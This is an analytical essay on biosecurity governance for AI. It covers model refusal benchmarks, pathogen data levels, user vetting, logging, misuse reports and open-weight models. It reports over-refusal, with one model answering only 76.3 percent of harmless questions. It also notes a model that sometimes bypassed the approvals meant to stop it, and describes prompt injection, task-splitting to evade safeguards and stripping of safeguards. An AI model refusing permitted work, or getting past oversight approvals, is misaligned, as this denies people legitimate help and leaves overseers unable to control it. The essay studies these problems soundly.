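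Marshall and colleagues also tested 52 models from ten developers, asking each model every question ten times. Three other AI models voted on whether each response contained the requested information. The share of hazardous questions refused ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 percent. Most of the harmless questions it refused were about subjects close to the dangerous ones.

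So the most cautious models do obstruct some legitimate users, but the trade-off between refusing hazardous questions and answering harmless ones is not fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5 percent of the hazardous questions when first tested and 73.5 percent in July 2026, with almost no change in how many harmless ones it answered. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the hazardous questions fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent. A scientist or regulator who relies on an earlier result may be wrong about how a model behaves today.

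Even the strongest models failed to catch one theme, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety and which accounted for more than 40 percent of their mistakes on hazardous questions. This is a weakness of sorting by hazard, since safeguards can miss a whole category unnoticed until someone tests it. The benchmark tests only direct questions in English. It does not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a persistent user could get past a refusal.

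### Biosecurity Data Levels: grading what models learn from

Another approach is to control the data a model learns from. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, February 2026) proposed doing this for a narrow range of new pathogen data. The proposal is mainly about biological AI models, many of which learn from genetic sequences. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, said her concern was not ChatGPT or Claude, according to Newsmax.

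Some evidence suggests that the data matter. Developers left certain virus data out of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and the models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But if the data are public, someone else can add them later, and in one experiment this improved Evo 2's predictions about viruses that infect people.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data. Each level adds controls to those of the level below.

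| Level | What a model could learn | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs, download limits and alerts for unusual use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Confirmed identity, physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
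| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use, and work inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential human pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance, with the tightest monitoring |

In a *trusted research environment*, scientists run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading it. Staff or software check the results before they are released. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Training a large AI model in such an environment would take far more computing power.

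The levels classify agents differently from the select agent list. Every restricted category concerns viruses, so data about the anthrax bacterium would be at level 0 even though the bacterium is a Tier 1 agent. Data about an unlisted virus could be at level 4. This is reasonable for a scheme meant to prevent pandemics, since anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, but it would be a poor guide to who should be allowed to possess a pathogen. The narrow focus also keeps the burden small. *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Pannu, estimates that about 1 percent of biological data would face extra restrictions.

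The scheme treats measurements of what a virus does as more dangerous than its sequence alone, because it assumes that the effects of a sequence are hard to predict. That assumption may turn out to be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict aspects of viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough from such data. The proposal also covers only newly created data, not existing public collections.

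Restrictions could do harm in an outbreak, when scientists everywhere need data on a new virus quickly. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response* (2026) raises this problem with a scenario in which the levels were already in force when the pandemic began. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This exception would have helped by March 2020, but it might not have in the first weeks, when officials were still deciding whether the outbreak was significant.

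### What *Catching bugs* recommended and what has happened since

Anderson-Samways and Acharya wrote in 2023 about licensing AI companies, but much of their argument also applies to individual requests. They judged the Federal Select Agent Program worthwhile overall. It had suspended or revoked ten institutions' registrations by 2016. But they thought it handled extreme, uncertain and fast-changing risks poorly, because experts will disagree about whether such risks meet a checklist's criteria and the checklist soon goes out of date. They recommended using checklists for known hazards and case-by-case risk assessment for the rest.

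They also tried to explain why the program had not adopted more risk assessment, although a government committee had suggested in 2015 that it explore the idea. A former CDC official told them that inspectors doubted they had the expertise, and that officials feared blame if they assessed a risk wrongly. With a checklist, officials could say that the laboratory should have followed it if something went wrong. AI companies may be tempted by lists for the same reason. A company that blocked every name on the government's list could claim it had done all that could reasonably be expected, even if its model answered the question about the altered virus.

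Later work mostly supports Anderson-Samways and Acharya's criticism of lists. The BioTIER questions show how much hazardous help a list of agents leaves out, and the White House's 2026 research funding policy replaced such a list with a risk test. The United States now has both a list and a risk test, roughly as they wanted, although the risk test is a condition of federal funding.

They were also right to warn that assessing risk is difficult. The 2010 committee they relied on thought it might take more than a century before anyone could reliably predict from an organism's genes how dangerous it is. That estimate now looks pessimistic, but regulators still cannot make such predictions reliably.

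Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", because people interpret such phrases differently. But they define their own levels by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They want experts to replace this wording with objective rules about virus families, types of data and quantities. Those rules would be much like a list, but with more detail than names alone.

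Anderson-Samways and Acharya also worried that people who know what a checklist covers will prepare for it. They cite a study of about 2,250 violations of the select agent rules, in which unannounced inspections found more high-risk violations than scheduled ones. An AI developer could similarly train a model to refuse the exact questions in a public test. SecureBio's benchmark partly avoids this, because organisations must request access and its authors withhold some questions to detect such training.

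### What a list can do inside a gate

A match with a list of agents is a better reason to examine a request closely than to refuse it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a filter for removing hazardous documents from a model's training data. It first checks each document against a blocklist of terms, which takes very little computing power. About 90 percent of documents pass this stage, and those with two or more blocked terms go to a classifier for closer examination. Anthropic has tested a related method that scores a document by how densely hazardous names occur in it, so a single passing mention has little effect on the score.

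A developer could treat questions to a model the same way. The word "plague" would prompt a closer look, and the doctor would still get her answer. The gate would need other triggers to catch the altered virus and the culture technique, because any document or question that avoids the listed terms passes the first stage, however dangerous.

The pathogen program already uses a list in this way for restricted experiments. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, the CDC received 113 requests from 2014 to 2021 for experiments that might be restricted. Only 20 were, and the CDC refused eight. The rules brought the proposals to the CDC's attention, and an official who knew the science then made the decision.

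A list can also set a minimum restriction. Developers could agree that no unvetted user gets detailed laboratory help with a Tier 1 agent, however harmless the request appears, while keeping information about treatment and general education open to everyone. This rule would be crude, but it would cover few questions and would not depend on a classifier correctly identifying a user's purpose. The full list of 63 agents would be too broad for this because it includes crop diseases and toxins that pose much less risk of catastrophe.

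Consistency between developers is another good reason to have a list. In the BioTIER test, the least cautious model answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions, so the most cautious model's refusals did little to keep those answers from a determined person. Companies can compare how they treat named agents much more easily than how they judge borderline cases, and an auditor can check that treatment. A shared list would not bind a developer that declined to use it, and the least cautious developers would have to change the most.

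The CDC and APHIS are the obvious bodies to maintain the list of agents, since they have the scientists and can draw on intelligence that companies never see. But they review the list slowly and have no duty to consider what AI can do. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules for data. Their proposal would guarantee scientists a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Such a board could also maintain categories of hazardous AI help, using the government's list as one source.

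Some of the work would involve secrets, and Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* offers a precedent for handling them. The company developed a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. The agency could not share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so Anthropic invented hundreds of test questions, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The agency checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the system.

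Biology would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, because far more people have legitimate questions about viruses, and a government agency could easily block too many of those questions. Publishing the categories would let biologists see what is restricted and argue for changes, while the test questions could stay private.

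## Whether individual screening could decide who gets AI help

FBI clearance to handle anthrax has little in common with a developer's approval to use a restricted model, though a microbiologist who has the clearance might expect it to count when she asks for the model.

| | FBI-cleared laboratory worker | Trusted-access user |
|---|---|---|
| Who is vetted | Everyone who could get hold of a select agent | Usually the organisation, which then chooses its own users |
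| By whom | The FBI searches, and the CDC or APHIS decides | The developer, with some US government involvement in Anthropic's biology program |
| Against which records | Criminal, immigration, mental health and intelligence databases | Documents and statements from the applicant, plus any checks the employer has run |
| For how long | Up to three years | No fixed term in OpenAI's contract |
| Monitoring | Automatic alerts about arrests, and observation by the employer for Tier 1 agents | Safety classifiers, and stored prompts and answers |
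| Penalty | Loss of access, and prison for serious offences | Loss of access without a refund, and liability for other people's claims |
| Appeal | In writing within 180 days, and then to a court | None in OpenAI's contract |

Vetting people for AI help with biology more like people seeking access to select agents would make sense if screeners could lawfully search the relevant records, the number of applicants was manageable, the person who passed the check was the one using the access, and a clean record predicted safe use.

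### Which records a company may search

A private company can learn a fair amount about an applicant without any new law. It can ask for a passport and compare the photograph with a live image, confirm her job with her university, read her published papers and search public court records. It can also check her name against the Treasury and Commerce Departments' lists of sanctioned people and organisations.

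To check an applicant's criminal record, the company would probably buy a report from a background-check firm, a transaction governed by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act requires the company to have a permitted purpose, and the applicant's written instructions are enough. If the company turns her down because of the report, it must tell her so and name the firm that supplied it, so that she can dispute any mistakes. It would therefore have to explain more to her than if it had refused her because of its own reviewer's doubts.

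Commercial background checks, the kind any landlord could order, draw mostly on court records and other public sources. The FBI's check differs because it uses restricted government databases, which a software company could not search even with the applicant's written consent.

The FBI also needs legal authority before it runs fingerprints for an employer or a licensing body. Congress has provided it for particular purposes, including employment in banking and unescorted access to nuclear power plants. A 1972 statute, Public Law 92-544, lets states obtain FBI records for employment and licensing if the state has passed a suitable law and the Attorney General approves it. The Bioterrorism Act provides the authority for select agents, but it covers people who need access to the agents themselves, so it does not extend to someone who only asks a model about anthrax.

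Anyone can request a copy of their own FBI criminal history, so an AI developer could ask applicants to supply one. That would be a poor substitute for government screening, because the copy contains no intelligence information and the developer would have to trust that it was genuine and current.

A law that opened FBI checks to AI users would have to settle several questions:

- which kinds of AI help require a check;
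- which agency makes the decision, since the FBI only reports what it finds;
- what disqualifies someone, because the restricted-person categories would bar a computational biologist over last summer's marijuana;
- whether the company sees the results or only a yes or no;
- whether the FBI keeps monitoring the person afterwards;
- how someone appeals.

An AI developer and a government agency could divide the vetting as in PreCheck, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) scheme that gives travellers faster airport screening. Private contractors take applicants' fingerprints, and the TSA does the background check and makes the decision. The developer could likewise collect fingerprints without seeing anyone's criminal record.

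Official proposals so far have focused on verifying identity or restricting AI systems rather than on screening individuals. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who rent computing power. The rule would not have required background checks, and it did not cover people who only use a finished model. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar is pushing for a ban on "superintelligent" AI, which would restrict systems without changing how users are vetted. Anthropic has asked for a statutory process that would let the government block unsafe releases, which also concerns models more than their users.

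### How many people would need a check

The FBI unit that screens laboratory workers is small by the standards of American background checks. It completed 88,536 assessments between early 2003 and July 2024, which is about 21.4 years:

88,536 ÷ 21.4 ≈ 4,100 checks a year.

Many more biologists might want AI help, though the number depends on who counts as a biologist. US government statistics count hundreds of thousands of life scientists, and broad industry counts, which include technicians and factory staff, reach about two million. The table uses round numbers and assumes a check every three years, as for select agents, and the program's historical rate of one restricted person per 177 checks.

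| People who need a check | Checks a year | Compared with 4,100 | People barred a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (a tenth of 300,000 life scientists) | 10,000 | 2.4 times | 56 |
| 300,000 (all of them) | 100,000 | 24 times | 565 |
| 2 million (everyone in a bioscience job) | 667,000 | 163 times | 3,800 |

The first year would be worse because everyone would apply at once. With 300,000 applicants, the unit would have about 73 times its usual workload.

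These numbers would overwhelm the present unit, but the government could handle them. PreCheck has more than 20 million members, and the FBI's system for firearm purchases handled more than 25 million checks in 2024, many of them within minutes. Those checks are quicker because software does most of the matching. In the select agent program, an analyst researches each applicant, and the FBI was still asking laboratories in 2024 to initial every page of the form. A large scheme would need either many more analysts or a less thorough check.

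The number of people who would need screening depends mainly on how much biology a developer restricts. Fable currently sends nearly all research questions in the life sciences to a weaker model, so anyone who does biology professionally has a reason to apply, and the middle row of the table applies. If developers withheld only the help that specialists consider seriously hazardous, most biologists would never need to apply. The top row would then be a closer estimate, and many of the people in it would already have select agent approval. A precise filter would therefore do more to make screening practical than faster FBI checks would.

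All of these figures are for the United States. A developer also has users in cities such as Nairobi and São Paulo, and the FBI may have no information about them. An American check would clear many of these users only because nobody had sent the FBI any records.

### Who is at the keyboard

A cleared laboratory worker has to turn up in person, so someone who borrowed her key card would have to walk past colleagues who know her face. An AI developer sees only an account. If a cleared microbiologist lets two doctoral students on her project use her login, their questions reach the company under her name and may look no different from hers.

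That kind of sharing is usually innocent, but resale is more worrying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Within days, they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude. Even a thorough check on the person who opened the account would have revealed nothing about the people asking the questions.

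Thieves can also take over an honest customer's access. In one of the hacking cases, criminals stole a company's *API keys*, the codes that let software use a model on the company's account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. OpenAI's 24-hour deadline for reporting unauthorised access starts only when somebody suspects it.

Only one of the misuse cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, and it concerned illicit copying of a model's abilities. The cases are not evidence that anyone has broken into a vetted biology account. But an account that unlocks restricted help would be worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and the people who sell access already know how to do it.

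Developers can borrow precautions from banks and hospitals. Each user can have a separate login tied to a physical security key, and the university can remove people when they leave. The developer can also question a login from an unexpected country. In 2025 Anthropic said that it vetted users by hand for exemptions from its classifiers and looked at the legitimacy of their organisation, compliance with its policies and information security. The check on information security is the most useful here, because an organisation that manages its passwords badly can't vouch for who is using them. But even good security only shows that the right key was present at login, and someone else could still be telling the user what to ask.

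AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the idea of a cleared user harder to apply. Suppose the microbiologist asks an agent to plan a month of experiments and goes home. By morning it may have sent thousands of requests under her name that she hasn't read. One group in Anthropic's report was developing guided weapons and ran several copies of Claude at once, each with a role such as writing code, doing research or reviewing the code. A single clearance can thus cover the work of a small team made up mostly of AI agents. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that researchers at RAND are studying how much agents reduce the expertise needed for biological work.

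An agent may also take instructions from someone other than its user, because outsiders can hide commands in the papers, web pages and emails it reads. This is called *prompt injection*. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more resistant to it than its earlier models on an outside test. The company also found that the model sometimes bypassed approvals meant to stop it. In August, Anthropic previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment, so an agent's mistakes may soon have more direct consequences in the lab.

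The rule that uncleared visitors to a laboratory must be escorted is a reasonable starting point. A developer could treat an AI agent as the visitor and give it its own credential, which would name the responsible scientist and limit the agent to her approved project. She would have to agree before the agent worked on any hazardous subject. The weakness is that a person who approves two hundred steps a day soon stops reading them.

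### An order to exclude foreign nationals

In June 2026, a US government order inadvertently tested how well an AI developer knew its users. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models on 12 June (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter directed the company to stop every foreign national from using the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

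Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Nobody would expect the seller of a public chatbot to know its customers' citizenship. The loss of Mythos 5 is more telling, because its few hand-picked users also lost access. If the company had had a list of each partner's individual users and their nationalities, it might have kept the Americans connected that evening.

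A select agent laboratory could have produced such a list fairly easily. The FBI's form has a separate question for applicants who are not US citizens or were born abroad, and the Responsible Official knows who is on the registration. Universities also track the nationality of staff who work with export-controlled technology, because showing it to a foreigner on campus can legally count as an export. So the information often exists, but the employer holds it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need their own controls to establish AI users' nationality.

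Nationality can be checked, but that does not make it a good test. A rule against all foreigners would exclude a large share of the doctoral students and junior researchers in American biology. The pathogen rules have a much narrower nationality bar, which excluded nobody in 2024. Larry Wayne Harris and Bruce Ivins, whose cases did most to shape those rules, were both Americans.

### Scientists with no obvious reason to fail a check

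In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The researchers were working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their names partly to protect them.

In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to do gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military institute. The blocked request led Anthropic's investigators to an intermediary platform whose users were in countries where the company does not offer its models.

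Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers limited that person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical. A customer of the dozen-user relay got much further with Opus 5, a far more capable model, which drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

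The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, in state-supported projects with largely medical aims. The classifier allowed most of that work, as Anthropic intended, because it screened for help that would let novices make known weapons. One researcher told Claude to describe certain toxins and viral proteins vaguely in official progress reports.

An FBI-style check would probably have passed all of these people, assuming the FBI had any records on them. Anthropic became suspicious because of the project, the institution behind it and the effort to hide both, rather than anything in the scientists' pasts.

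Anthropic also points to Biopreparat, the Soviet program that developed biological weapons. Most of its thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head and defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after a promotion. An honest scientist can contribute to a weapon without knowing it, and checking that scientist's record or conducting an interview would not reveal the danger.

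A records check would still have some value. It would exclude people with known ties to violent groups, and anyone who gave their fingerprints would know that the authorities could find them. But because malice is rare, screening for it flags many more innocent people than guilty ones, and these five cases suggest that reviewing the institution and the project would find more than a records check would.

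In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the researchers for using Claude from countries the company does not serve. It could enforce that rule without deciding whether the research was malicious. Under that rule alone, a researcher doing the same work in Boston would presumably have kept her account.

### The sceptics' response

The scepticism that Reuters reported has decent grounds. The Florida news station WDBO noted that the report appeared two days after an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation over the conduct of AI companies, and shortly before a planned public share sale. The conclusion also suits Anthropic, which argues that trusted programs are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities and sells access through such a program.

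Outsiders have little to check the account against because Anthropic left out the scientists' names, institutions and countries. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* attributes this partly to the company's uncertainty about what the researchers were trying to do. A user who hides his location may only want a good chatbot that isn't sold in his country.

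Casar, by contrast, took the danger seriously. Common Dreams quoted his complaint that the public was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

The report is more credible where its findings are unflattering to Anthropic. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of being banned, the platform's researchers continued to reach Claude, and the classifier missed or permitted much of what the company found troubling. Anthropic also says that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude. It seems reasonable to accept that scientists hid their identities and locations to use American models for dual-use research. It remains unknown, apparently even to Anthropic, whether anyone was working on a weapon.

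### Whether logs make up for weak screening

Developers have a good reply to most of these doubts because they can keep every request and every answer, whereas storing a vial in a freezer leaves no record of what anyone does with it. A reviewer can compare what a scientist asked for, in her own words, with the project that the developer approved.

The September cases support this because they revealed the kind of information that no records check could have produced. One blocked request led investigators to an entire platform. In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse.

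Reading the logs also looks affordable. Suppose that 30,000 vetted users each send 20 requests every working day, and that software picks out one request in a thousand for a person to read:

30,000 × 20 × 0.001 = 600 requests a day.

At ten minutes each, that is 100 hours of work, or about 13 full-time reviewers. For 300,000 users, it would take around 125 reviewers. A large AI company could pay for that, but the reviewers would have to be biologists and would sometimes need much longer than ten minutes.

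The harder problems are that the log may omit or obscure misuse, and that someone may read it too late. The chikungunya platform reached Claude partly through a service with *zero data retention*, which means the provider does not store the conversations. Some users also divided their work into small, harmless-looking pieces. In one of the hacking cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over several sessions. The grant application took an hour, so a reviewer who read the log the next morning would have found the work already finished.

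People who know that one company is monitoring them can also switch to another company's model. The chikungunya platform's operator automated this with software that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Each company's log then records only some of the requests. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers affected, and vetting programs would work better if developers routinely did this.

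Logs are most useful when the developer also knows who the user is. A reviewer who has the user's verified name, employer and approved project can contact someone about a suspicious conversation. Without a verified name, the reviewer can trace it only to an account, which the user can quickly replace. Identity checks and logging are therefore more useful together than either is alone, which is a better reason to verify individuals than any prediction about their character.

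### What monitoring costs in privacy

An individual check would require scientists to give a company a passport, a face scan and perhaps a criminal history, all of which would attract hackers. Much of this risk could be avoided if the government did the check and gave the company only a yes or no.

Their research is harder to protect, because the log must be detailed to be useful. A scientist's conversations with a model may include her best unpublished ideas. Two people familiar with Anthropic's efforts told Reuters (carried by Business Standard) that customers may worry about the company learning from drug programs that compete with its own, even though it keeps their data separate. Anthropic's planned system, which leaves the stored conversations with the customer, would help, but it was not yet available to Mythos users when the company launched the latest version.

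The privacy question is different when a government reads the information about users. Anthropic argues that what it learns from users could lead to policy action and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. That benefits the public if someone is building a weapon, but it also means that a private company reads scientists' drafts and decides which ones to describe to the authorities. Most of the 35 efforts Anthropic examined in that search were ordinary research.

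People who work with select agents already accept inspections, inventories and reports from colleagues, so vetted users who ask for hazardous help can reasonably accept monitoring too. But pathogen inspectors are public officials who work under published regulations, while OpenAI can change its conditions by posting new ones. A developer could narrow this difference by publishing how often its staff read vetted users' conversations and how often they pass information to a government.

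### Institutions that cannot qualify

Programs that vet organisations favour those with the most administrators. OpenAI requires an organisation to have someone in charge of insider threats, and a drug company can easily name that person. In a start-up with four employees, the person in charge is quite likely to also be the main insider who needs oversight.

Money is a smaller obstacle for academics than it might appear, because Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits for a research project and any researcher may apply. But credits do not give access to restricted biology help, so a poorly funded laboratory can receive them and still be unable to ask its most important questions.

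According to Axios, Steph Guerra of RAND has argued for tiers of access to the most easily misused biological data, so that "legitimate scientists" can use it. But it is hard for scientists to prove to a stranger that they are legitimate. A reviewer in San Francisco knows Johns Hopkins but may never have heard of a provincial public health laboratory in the Congo, which could be the first to see the next Ebola outbreak. If that laboratory waits weeks for approval while the virus spreads, the delay could harm people far beyond the province.

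Scientists without a famous employer currently have little to show an AI developer as evidence that they are legitimate. Individual screening could help by giving them a credential from a trusted public body. The select agent rules do not offer this, because a person can get approval only through a registered institution. An AI scheme could accept individuals more readily, and a larger university or a health ministry could sponsor those whose employers are too small to supervise them. Sponsors would want some protection from liability before agreeing.

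### Refusal without an appeal

A private company is usually free to choose its customers, and a biologist rejected by one developer can try another. That is adequate while the models are a convenience. But if they become as important to biology as the developers expect, a laboratory that is refused access might be unable to compete for grants, and it would have few other companies to try. If companies shared information about dangerous users, a biologist whom the first company had misjudged would find it even harder to get access elsewhere.

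When the government cut off Anthropic's models in June, the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A scientist whose application Anthropic rejects could reasonably ask the company for the same thing.

A company that refuses or suspends a user's access should explain why, as far as it can without revealing how to avoid detection. Someone who did not make that decision should review it and give the user an answer by a fixed date. Anthropic does drug research of its own, so its reviewer should come from outside the company. Several developers could share a small panel of biologists and security specialists, which could report how often it overturned a refusal.

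The workload from appeals would probably be modest. The select agent program had nearly 9,000 approved people in 2024 and received four appeals. At the same rate, a scheme with 300,000 users would receive about 135 a year. The true number would be higher, because "clear public benefit" is much more open to dispute than a criminal conviction.

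## Controlling information compared with controlling material

Vetting users only prevents misuse if the people a developer turns away have to do without the help. Someone whom the government refuses a sample of smallpox has almost nowhere else to go. Someone whom an AI company refuses may be able to download a different model that evening. The argument against the whole analogy starts from this difference:

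1. Few places hold dangerous pathogens.
2. Those places can count their samples.
3. A person who can't get a sample legally will struggle to find another.
4. Anyone who has AI help can copy it, and nobody keeps an inventory of it.
5. People whom one AI developer refuses can get similar help elsewhere.
6. A gate on one developer's model therefore restrains only people who would have obeyed the rules anyway.

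### How scarce the pathogens are

The claims about scarcity fit smallpox well. The disease has not occurred naturally since the late 1970s, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus.

Most agents on the list are found in many more places than the 230 registered institutions. The anthrax bacterium lives in soil on several continents and regularly kills cattle. Plague circulates among wild rodents in the western United States, where a handful of people catch it in a typical year. Ricin comes from the castor bean, a common garden plant. Hospitals also repeatedly find listed agents in patients' samples.

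Counting is imperfect too, because microbes replicate and an inventory can't reveal a stolen trace.

The American rules therefore can't depend on making these agents unobtainable. They make unauthorised possession a crime, and they push anyone who wants a reliable, well-studied strain towards a laboratory that keeps records. The second effect is easy to underestimate. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. It used a strain of the kind vets use to vaccinate animals, and there were no known infections.

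So a control can do some good even when the thing it controls is neither scarce nor exactly counted, which weakens the argument against restricting access to AI. But a bacterial culture needs a room, equipment and somebody to tend it, and police who find it have evidence of a crime. A copy of an open-weight model needs only a computer and is legal to own.

### What a developer can keep hold of

Anyone who has an AI model's answers can copy them, but the model itself is much harder to copy when the developer runs it on its own servers. The developer can limit which employees have access to the parameters, much as a laboratory locks its freezer. The user receives only text, which she can forward to anyone. Nothing will appear to be missing, although the developer's log records what it supplied.

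Control over a hosted model is weaker than control over a vial of a select agent, but much stronger than control over a published paper. A single answer is usually a small part of a model's usefulness, because experiments go wrong and the user returns with a photograph and another question. In the laboratory trial described below, participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. A developer that suspends a user withholds every later answer. The user can still share a saved transcript, but it helps the next person only if she runs into the same problems.

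With an open-weight model the developer has no such control. It cannot recall the model, suspend a user or read a log.

### How much is already open

Steph Guerra said in an interview that RAND tested several open-weight models in 2026 and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of the leading hosted models. She also thinks many capable actors could remove the open-weight models' safeguards, which her team found cheap and easy to do. Developers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, but she said it is unclear whether they will ever succeed. She did not name the models or give scores, so it is hard to tell how large any remaining differences in capability are.

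Developers of open models also tend to test them too little. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation standards for models that anyone can modify, then reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all the standards, and most met none.

Some newer open models come with substantial safety training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Those figures describe the model as released. If RAND's finding also applies to Beam, they are weak evidence of how an altered copy would behave.

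Biological AI models are often open too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. The analysts who made the count examined 57 of the most advanced tools and found that 82.5 percent had at least one open component. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open, but that group is only part of the 57, so a few tools either way would change the percentage noticeably.

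The analysts also found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how hard it was to obtain. Developers do not seem to be restricting access to the riskier tools, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework recommends that they do.

General language models could make the remaining restrictions on biological tools less effective. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that advanced models may help people approximate a restricted tool from public materials or restore abilities that its makers deliberately left out. Operating such tools also used to take training. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could manage the first steps, but had not yet tested whether the agents could use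 the tools to design anything.

Openness has benefits, including for some people whom vetting serves badly. A provincial laboratory unknown to AI companies can run an open model without asking anyone. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, makes a similar case about computer security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that his company used an open model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The same article quotes a critic who thinks this argument is overstated, because attackers adapt in a week and a hospital cannot.

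*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for selective openness because careless releases now could rule out safe ones later. In biology, that might mean publishing most models freely and holding back the few that could help someone cause a pandemic. This approach would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

### Whether the help makes a difference

Two studies published in February 2026 tested how much AI adds to what novices can do with the internet alone, and got very different results.

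In the laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type common in gene therapy.

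The main measure was whether someone completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). With AI, 68.8 percent of people succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3 percent without it, but a gap of that size could plausibly be due to chance (P = 0.059). People with AI also tended to get further. A larger share of them got through at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

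After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have made success less likely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer people finished the trial than they had planned, so it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and some participants barely used the models. The result is decent evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models on people with no training, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

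The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used only tasks done on a computer. Its 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or completed programming tasks with or without AI, in some cases over as long as 13 hours. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5 percent without AI to over 17 percent with it. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds.

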